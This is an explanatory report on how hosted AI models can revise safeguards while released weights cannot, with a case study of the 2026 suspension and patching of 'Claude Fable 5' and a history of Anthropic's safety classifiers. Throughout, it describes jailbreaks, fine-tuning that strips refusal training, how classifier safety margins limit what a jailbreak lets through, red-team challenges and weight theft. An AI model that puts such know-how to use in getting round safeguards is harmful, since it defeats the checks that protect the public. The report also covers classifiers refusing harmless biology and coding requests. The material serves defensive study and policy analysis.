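# Patchable safeguards behind APIs versus static safeguards in released weights

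## What a host can change and what a release fixes

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to turn a question into an answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion of them, in a file of 60.8 GiB. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Developers of hosted models, such as Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, keep the weights on servers that they or a licensed cloud company control. People use these models through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call these models open source, though most come without the training code and data that the term implies.

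Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks such as making a weapon or breaking into a network. A host can change them at any time, but a developer that publishes a model's weights can't change the safeguards in the released copies, even as people learn new ways to get past them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), ranks release options by degree of access, from models that no outsider can use, through apps and APIs, to weights that come with code and data and no restrictions. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the decisive boundary at the point where the public can download the weights. Until then, a developer can still update filters, revoke access, monitor usage or shut the system down, but it loses all of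 these options once the weights are public.

Open weights have benefits. Outside researchers can examine the model, users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and people with little money can adapt it to uses such as a minority language. Open-weight models are also capable. Bengio and colleagues put the best of them less than a year behind the best hosted models, and Kim (2026), in *The Open-Weight Problem*, gives an average lag of about three months. Hall writes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models highlights the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer.

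### The layers of a hosted defense

The innermost layer is refusal training, which makes the model itself decline harmful requests. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says that when a question has both good and bad uses, such as one about virology experiments, the model explains the science in general terms and withholds the practical steps a novice would need. People get past refusal training with jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that defeat its safeguards without changing its weights. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests.

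Refusal training has improved a good deal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of jailbreak tests on hacking, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards still have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise notes that its jailbreak tests target only the main model and so measure a single layer of the defense.

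Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model and usually smaller, that screen requests and answers and can block them. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that read both sides of a conversation as it happens and block information useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The operator has to decide how strict a classifier should be. In a 2026 post on its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic says it set a wide safety margin for hacking requests, so a request must look clearly safe to get through. This causes more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

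A host can also apply different rules to different accounts. Anthropic vets some organizations by hand and lifts the classifiers' restrictions for them where their work requires it. For accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk, the model refuses a broader range of requests. Users can lose their accounts for misuse, and in egregious cases OpenAI may inform the police.

The last layer is review after the fact. Anthropic checks past conversations with classifiers that can outperform the live ones because no user is waiting for an answer. The company also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks, and hires firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen login keys. These measures help the company learn of failures sooner, but they don't block requests.

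### What travels with a download

Of these layers, only refusal training is part of the released weights. A developer can publish a classifier alongside them, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off. Account rules and later review require a server between the user and the model, which a downloaded copy doesn't have.

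OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the company used the term "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around these open-weight models. Some of those people would have to rebuild the protections that OpenAI's hosted products include. After release, OpenAI could not add safeguards or revoke access.

Hardware requirements partly limit who can run a released model. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory, and the larger one runs on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU). But in *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally would take at least $200,000 worth of GPUs. Renting GPUs is often easier than buying them. The cost deters casual users whatever their purpose, and the developer can't control whom it deters.

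The safeguards released with a model's weights are also the easiest to attack. According to Bengio and colleagues, someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on a small set of examples, until it serves a harmful purpose or loses its earlier safety training. They can also delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Such changes to a model's weights or internal workings are called tampering, and a user who can reach the model only through an app has far less scope for them. An attacker can study the open model unmonitored for as long as they like, and may find weaknesses that work against similar hosted models too.

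Kim explains that the method succeeds because refusal training teaches a model not to use certain knowledge without removing it. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make undoing them take more resources. The resources required vary a great deal between models.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a protection that is harder for users to strip out, because it leaves less for tampering to uncover. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that this resists harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defenses added after training, though it may also weaken some useful abilities. However, Casper and colleagues report that one such filter was ineffective on gpt-oss, and a model can still read the missing material in a document that the user supplies.

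### How long a flaw stays open

Suppose someone discovers a way past a safeguard. On a hosted model, the flaw stays open for the time the host takes to learn of it plus the time it takes to patch it, a patch being any change to a deployed safeguard after someone finds a flaw:

exposure of a hosted model = time to learn + time to patch

A flaw in released weights remains for as long as anyone uses that copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot make users adopt it. Attackers are the least likely to upgrade. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take the old version down, which hinders casual users but does not affect copies already downloaded.

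Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might need new defenses and take weeks to months to address. Its 2026 draft scale for rating jailbreaks allows for some that have no near-term fix because they exploit a fundamental capability of the model. How long a host takes to learn of a jailbreak is harder to estimate, because an attacker who finds a good one has every reason to keep it secret. A flaw the host never learns of remains exploitable on a hosted model, as it would in released weights.

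In an example with invented numbers, attackers find a new universal jailbreak every 60 days on average, at random times, for a hosted model and an open-weight model alike. One host learns of each flaw after 20 days and patches it 5 days later. Another takes 200 days to learn of each flaw and 90 more to patch it. The figures for the hosts assume a service that has been running for some time.

| Invented case | Each flaw stays open for | Flaws open at once | Share of time with at least one flaw open |
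|---|---|---|---|
| Fast host | 25 days | 0.4 on average | 34% |
| Slow host | 290 days | 4.8 on average | 99% |
| Released weights | As long as the copy is in use | 6 after one year, 18 after three | All of it, once attackers find the first flaw |

The average number of open flaws is the exposure time divided by the gap between discoveries, which is about 0.4 for the fast host (25/60) and 4.8 for the slow one (290/60). An attacker needs only one working jailbreak, so the slow host is hardly better protected against jailbreaks than the developer that released its weights. Hosting allows a quick response but doesn't guarantee one. Most of the slow host's exposure in this example comes from the 200 days before it learns of a flaw.

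The table leaves out two things. First, someone who holds the weights can tamper with them instead of waiting for a jailbreak, so released weights are more exposed than the count of flaws suggests. Second, the table doesn't show how much harm that exposure adds. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, argues that today's models will be trivial to jailbreak in 2035 and that some of their abilities, above all in biology, will be just as deadly then. A host can retire an old model, whereas old copies of released weights stay in circulation. But an attacker in 2035 will probably have newer and better open-weight models to choose from, and an old copy adds danger only if it offers something they do not. Bengio and colleagues call this added danger the marginal risk of a release, and warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can add up.

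### Four advantages of hosting

Speed of response is only one reason why a hosted model may be harder to misuse. The advantage has four parts:

- **Withheld weights.** Attackers do not have the weights, so they cannot tamper with them directly.
- **Outside layers.** Classifiers and other checks sit on the server, where users cannot switch them off.
- **Revision.** The host can change the defense after release, or withdraw the model.
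- **Cut-off.** The host can suspend or restrict the accounts of people who misuse the model.

Only revision and cut-off count as defender adaptivity, which is the developer's ability to change the defense or act against users after release. A company that launches a hosted model with good classifiers, then never updates it or bans a customer, still benefits from withheld weights and outside layers. Attackers cannot fine-tune the refusals away, and the classifiers still block whatever they blocked on launch day.

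Casper and colleagues list difficulties with open-weight models that correspond closely to the four parts: users can disable external safeguards, tamper with the model and spread copies irreversibly, and nobody can monitor or moderate its use centrally. They don't show how much a release loses through each one. The usual comparison between hosted and open-weight models doesn't separate these losses, so it can credit patching with stopping an attack that a classifier stopped on the first day.

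Besides closing holes in its safeguards, a host can roll back a deployed version to an earlier one or withdraw it entirely. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide after a US export order (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A host can also start with cautious safeguards, because it can loosen them later if they turn out to be too strict. After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier so that it would block far fewer harmless requests.

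A monitoring system that records suspicious use is an outside layer, but it also contributes to adaptivity when the host acts on the record by closing an account or retraining a classifier. For each case ahead, the question is which of the four parts produced the result, and whether the imaginary company that never changed its defense would have done as well.

### Arrangements in between

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. A cloud company runs the model and sells access, which Solaiman and colleagues call managed hosting. APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026) gives the example of GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. It is too large for a laptop, but anyone can pay for an API or rent a machine with several GPUs. The company behind such an API can log requests, add and revise classifiers, and ban customers, but only on its own service.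 A banned customer can go to another company, or rent the hardware and run the weights without these checks.

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer sends examples, and the host trains a private variant whose weights never leave the server. This access weakens the benefit of withholding the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies showing that models are vulnerable to tampering used such fine-tuning services. The host can still inspect the examples, screen the variant's answers and close the account.

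Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use them much like open weights, unaffected when the host patches its service or closes an account. The stolen model may well be more capable than any the public can download. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, though Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 after the company had shared them with approved researchers. OpenAI says it protects its weights with access controls, limits on outgoing data and checks on insiders. Bengio and colleagues doubt that such measures would stop the best-resourced attackers, and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

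## Claude Fable 5: suspension, patch and return in summer 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the company switched it off worldwide to comply with a US government order, and on July 1 it brought the model back with a new safety classifier. In August it loosened another classifier, which had blocked almost every question about biology.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

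Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with the strongest safeguards it had ever put on a model. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At launch, that model was Claude Opus 4.8.

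Before the launch, Anthropic's own teams, private firms and government bodies in the US and UK spent thousands of hours trying to break these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought someone probably would eventually. The company required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks afterwards.

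The classifiers have to separate attacks from ordinary security work, which often involves the same skills. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. In the table below, an exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
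| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into a network to test it, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws | Allow, with some false positives |

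Anthropic has since set up a verification program for security professionals. The program has three levels of access, and the safeguards on Anthropic's newer models vary by level.

Requests in the two middle rows are the hardest to sort, because a defender and an attacker may send the same one. Anthropic therefore has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

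A wide margin also limits what a small jailbreak can get through. Suppose a classifier rates each request for danger from 0 to 100, and that requests are truly harmful from 70 upward (the numbers are invented). If the classifier blocks everything from 70, a jailbreak that makes each request look 20 points safer lets through harmful requests with true ratings up to 89. If it blocks everything from 40, the same jailbreak lets through only requests with true ratings below 60, none of which are harmful. However, the classifier then also blocks harmless requests rated between 40 and 69. A jailbreak that takes off 40 points would still let through requests with true ratings up to 79, including some harmful ones.

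Real jailbreaks affect some requests more than others, and many unlock only one specific behavior. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the safety margin or slightly beyond, and narrow but harmful if it unlocks a particular dangerous behavior. It worries most about universal jailbreaks.

### The first three days

Claims of jailbreaks began almost at once. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 giving information on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had gotten around the model's own refusals but had not defeated the classifiers. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

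The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had more success. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a June 9 post by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team. Within a few hours of getting access, the team had a jailbreak that got the model to give malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps in a row using software tools. The institute described this as substantial progress toward a universal jailbreak.

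A report from Amazon led to the suspension. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon reportedly took its findings to Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House officials then asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem, and the NSA replied that it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails.

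The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. IAPP quotes another official calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that officials first asked Anthropic to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem, and that the company never refused to fix it.

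President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, but developers' cooperation was voluntary and the order created no license that officials could withhold. The Commerce Department used export law instead. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12.

### Why a rule about foreign nationals cut off everyone

The letter required Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The department treated use of the models through an API as an export, even though the weights did not move. US citizens could lawfully have kept using both models.

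To keep serving citizens, Anthropic would have had to separate them from foreigners that evening, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A billing address or internet connection may show where someone is, but not their citizenship.

Many people also reach a model through another company's software, such as a coding tool or automated agent that sends requests under its owner's account. The person behind a request may be a foreign employee or contractor. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that such indirect use can count as a "deemed export", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner within the country. Anthropic would therefore have needed to know the nationalities of its customers and their staff. It disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

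A host can cut off particular users only if it can identify them. Anthropic couldn't, so it had to withdraw the models. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the NSA had been using Mythos 5 and was among those affected. Two weeks later, on June 26, the government let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again. The exemption covered trusted partners and their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. Fable 5, whose users were far more numerous and less familiar, remained unavailable.

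The order's legality was disputed. According to Mayer Brown, companies had relied on three Commerce Department opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, which held that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order overturned. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and that the law did not require them to. The order took effect within hours because a few companies controlled every server that ran the models.

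### The patch and its price

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. On June 30 it announced that the classifier stopped the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It said that in the remaining cases Fable 5 might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls the same day, and access began to return on July 1.

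The order's withdrawal is weak evidence of how much the patch achieved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Besides the classifier, Anthropic had offered the government earlier access to its new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original and patched safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI judged both extraordinarily strong, so its verdict doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

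The dates do show how withdrawal changes the exposure of a hosted model. The public could use the reported technique on Fable 5 for about three days, from the release to the suspension. The patched version arrived almost 19 days after that. This is well beyond the 1 to 10 days that Anthropic had given in 2025 for an ordinary adjustment to its classifiers, though the time included negotiations with the government and says little about how long the training took. By switching the model off, a host can end the exposure before it has a patch:

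exposure with withdrawal = time to learn + time to withdraw

The suspension disrupted everyone who was using the model for purposes unrelated to the jailbreak. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause to recall a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases. A host in its position would seldom suspend a model on its own initiative. The episode did affect at least one other launch. On June 26, after talks with government officials, OpenAI said it would initially offer three GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners.

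The patch's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and those requests go to Opus 4.8. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports the same trade-off, but Anthropic did not quantify it. Without that figure, a 99 percent block rate is hard to judge, since a classifier that blocked every request about code would score even higher. Security research can also trigger the classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* reports that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 when asked for recent literature on jailbreaks for an article on the subject.

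### Loosening the biology classifier

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers blocked almost all questions about biology, because Anthropic's tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic explains that legitimate and dangerous biology research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Training a classifier to make such distinctions takes time, and waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, so Anthropic chose to launch with a blunt classifier and refine it later.

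Anthropic released the refined classifier on August 7. To build it, the company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block, describing the harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and outside experts to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier diverted about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a weaker model than the old one did.

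People can now use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology, and health professionals get more help with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that professional researchers and drug developers can't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

The 85 percent figure is the drop in how much the classifier blocks, so it doesn't show how many dangerous requests now get through. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research questions, but didn't report what share it misses.

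The developer of an open-weight model could also loosen its safeguards by publishing a more permissive version, and users would have good reason to adopt it. But the developer gains much less from starting out strict, because anyone who finds the safeguards inconvenient can remove them.

### Ranking jailbreaks by severity

During the dispute in June, AI companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from it, and ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause harm.

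| Axis | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools or models can do the same | The output equals an expert's work, or speeds up experts significantly |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
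| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has no near-term fix, becomes more dangerous when combined with other open flaws, or produces a single answer that is alarming enough by itself. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's sample ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a standard example of a database attack, of the kind found in common tutorials, gets CJS-0.

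Capability gain carries more weight than the other axes. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a logging software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find it at that time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high and the other three axes would have counted too. Reviewers could then have raised the level further, because the flaw was new, critical and in software that many systems relied on.

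If a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero and the result is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it. In 2021, an attacker could not have got the same help anywhere else.

This helps a host decide what to fix first. Suppose one report describes a popular prompt that gets the model to find Log4Shell, and another describes a laborious technique, known only to the person reporting it, that reveals unknown flaws in widely used software. The popular prompt would score high for ease and discoverability but still be rated CJS-0, so the host should work on the laborious technique first. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms their severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports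 around the clock.

On the scale, a jailbreak's capability gain falls when a new open-weight model can do what the jailbroken hosted model does, and a patch becomes less urgent. This is a sensible way to prioritize a safety team's work, but a lower score may only mean that the same dangerous capability is now freely available in a model that nobody can patch.

The newsletter Resilient Cyber criticizes the scale for leaving out where the model is running, although the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. It also objects that the companies that maintain the scale would be grading their own failures. It favors moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organization where the newsletter's author is a founding member of a rival scoring project. The newsletter also cites the record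 of CVSS, the scale for software flaws on which Anthropic modeled its own. The US government recently stopped using CVSS scores to set its agencies' repair deadlines because they don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a flaw.

### Whether Amazon found a real jailbreak

On Anthropic's own scale, its evidence would put the Amazon finding at or near CJS-0. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, all identified the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified. Every model tested, including the small and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it holds, the suspension and the patch denied attackers a capability that they could get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

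Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed the guardrails at all. Anthropic had shown her the report and asked for her opinion. She was not paid for it, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris writes that the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 helped them repair the code, and after several manual steps they also had scripts to test the repairs. She argues that defenders need this kind of help every day and that a model that gives it is working as it should.

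By her description, the flaws were either already known or planted for the experiment, so finding them could not show that the researchers had unlocked what makes Mythos 5 dangerous, its ability to find vulnerabilities that other models miss.

The government considered the flaw much more serious. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said of Jassy's reported intervention, "It wasn't based on a phone call." But the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern. On June 26, the think tank CNAS (2026) still considered the flaw's severity contested.

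The public evidence favors the milder reading, because it includes a description of the experiment by a named expert who read the report, while the case for the more serious reading rests largely on officials' statements. But this evidence isn't conclusive, since Anthropic and Moussouris were responding to a single report, and the government may have had findings from the other five companies that neither of them saw.

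Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's patch blocked the reported technique almost completely, but it also made Fable 5 less useful for routine coding and debugging, the work she had warned about. Nearly 80 security executives and experts shared her broader concern and signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

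A company that never changed its defense would have left the Amazon technique usable, though this would have added little danger if Anthropic is right about Kimi K2.7. Most of the protection against serious misuse came from layers outside the model that were already running on June 9, above all the classifiers. By Anthropic's account, the classifiers' wide safety margin confined the bypass to low-risk work. Being able to revise the deployment also let Anthropic close the remaining gap, and suspend the model while the company and officials argued about how large the gap was.

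The figure of over 99 percent applies only to the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic gave no figure for the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had built, or for unreported techniques. It said on June 30 that no one had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that expert researchers were still looking for one. They will probably keep finding smaller jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber reports that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A host that blocks one technique completely will still have others to find and patch.

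## Anthropic's classifiers, 2024 to 2026: what each round of retraining gained

The patch for Fable 5 was one revision in a longer series. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic describing the model's launch classifiers as an extension of ones it had been running for some time. Anthropic researchers have published tests of several earlier versions, from a November 2024 experiment with quick retraining to a new design in January 2026. Some changes responded to known attacks. Others made the classifiers more accurate or reduced the compute needed to run them, and would have helped whatever attackers did next.

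### Learning from one example of an attack

By late 2024, attackers had broken some of the best published defenses against jailbreaks within hours of their release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) suggested that hosts watch for new jailbreaks and retrain their filters as soon as they had seen a few examples, rather than keep looking for a defense that withstands every attack.

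A few examples aren't enough to train on, so the method uses a language model to generate more. The model takes one observed jailbreak and writes many variants that use the same approach to ask for other harmful things. The filter then trains on these variants and an equal number of harmless requests. In the experiment, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 70B attempted 1,000 variants of each kind of attack.

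To measure the effect, the team built a benchmark called RapidResponseBench. It covers six published kinds of jailbreak, each in an ordinary version and an altered version that simulates an attacker changing a known jailbreak to get around a patch. The researchers drew harmful requests at random from a standard list, 100 for the training examples and 100 for each of two tests, with no overlap. They trained the filter only on ordinary versions. One test measures whether the filter detects a known attack used with a new request, and the other whether the patch still works when the attack changes.

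The filter was Llama Guard 2, a small open-weight classifier from Meta that screens requests before they reach the model. The team tested it with OpenAI's hosted GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared five ways to use the variants, including text-matching rules and a reminder added to each user's request. Fine-tuning the filter worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of ordinary versions by a factor of more than 240 and that of altered versions by a factor of more than 15.

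When the filter trained only on the observed examples, repeated many times, the two versions together still succeeded about 12 percent of the time. Training with the full set of variants cut this to about 1.3 percent. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants had a smaller effect, reducing the success rate by about 40 percent.

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increase minimal for the fine-tuned filter, whose threshold they had set to keep the earlier refusal rate. But they note that the harmless requests in both training and testing came from WildChat, so the filter had partly learned to recognize harmless requests from that collection. The increase may be larger for a host's real users, who may ask for other things.

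The benchmark starts once the host has found a successful attack, so it shows that patching can be quick but doesn't measure how long the host takes to learn of an attack. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody probed the retrained filter for what it still missed. Peng and colleagues add that quick retraining is a poor defense where a single answer could cause great harm, since the harm may come before the host responds. It suits cases where an attacker needs help for a long time. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report assumes that biological and chemical weapons are such a case, and that a novice would need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months.

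### Training data from written rules

Anthropic published the first Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of what to allow and what to block, called a constitution, so the classifiers don't depend on anyone having seen an attack. For chemical weapons, the list allows topics such as high-school chemistry and common medications, and blocks topics such as buying and purifying restricted chemicals.

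A language model writes requests for every harmless and harmful category on the list, and a version of the model without refusal training answers them. The researchers use software to translate and reword these exchanges and to disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have another model invent new attacks. They train the classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless requests. To cover a new danger, the host edits the list and repeats the process. Anthropic did much the same when it loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026.

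The 2025 system had two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers. After each token (a word or part of a word) that the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and it stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In a hypothetical case where the threshold is 0.6 and the estimates for the first four tokens would be 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, the answer would stop at the third token, and the lower fourth estimate would make no difference. The researchers therefore gradually shifted the training from the latest estimate to the highest one so far.

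Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break a prototype of its classifiers, which was designed to block questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over two months, 183 people took an active part and spent more than 3,000 hours by Anthropic's estimate. They had to find one technique that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, even though an answer needed only half the detail of one from an unguarded model to count. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

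For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested it against a large set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts involving chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. The paper reports a similar result for attempts disguised in ways that were absent from the training data.

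Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers increased computing by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The latter amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. The refusal rate fell from the prototype's 44 percent partly because the new version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's full list of topics, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. That is still a large improvement, and it came from clearer rules and better calibration.

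Sharma and colleagues also measured how much protection each layer added, using a random tenth of the prompts from the red-teaming. About 16 percent of these prompts succeeded against a model with no safeguards. The figure is low because participants had often watered down their questions to get past the classifiers. Refusal training reduced it only to about 14 percent. The classifiers, which run outside the model, reduced it much further, to 2 percent with the classifier for requests and 0.5 percent with both.

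### A week without patches

Anthropic next opened the chemical-weapons version to the public, from February 3 to 10, 2025. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and 339 of them got past at least one question, spending a combined total of about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls the event a bug bounty, but it was separate from the earlier program for invited participants, which had found no universal jailbreak.

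Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, so the demo comes close to testing a hypothetical host that launches with good classifiers and never updates them. The classifiers held off several hundred capable attackers for five days. After that, anyone who learned the winning technique could have kept using it against an unchanged system.

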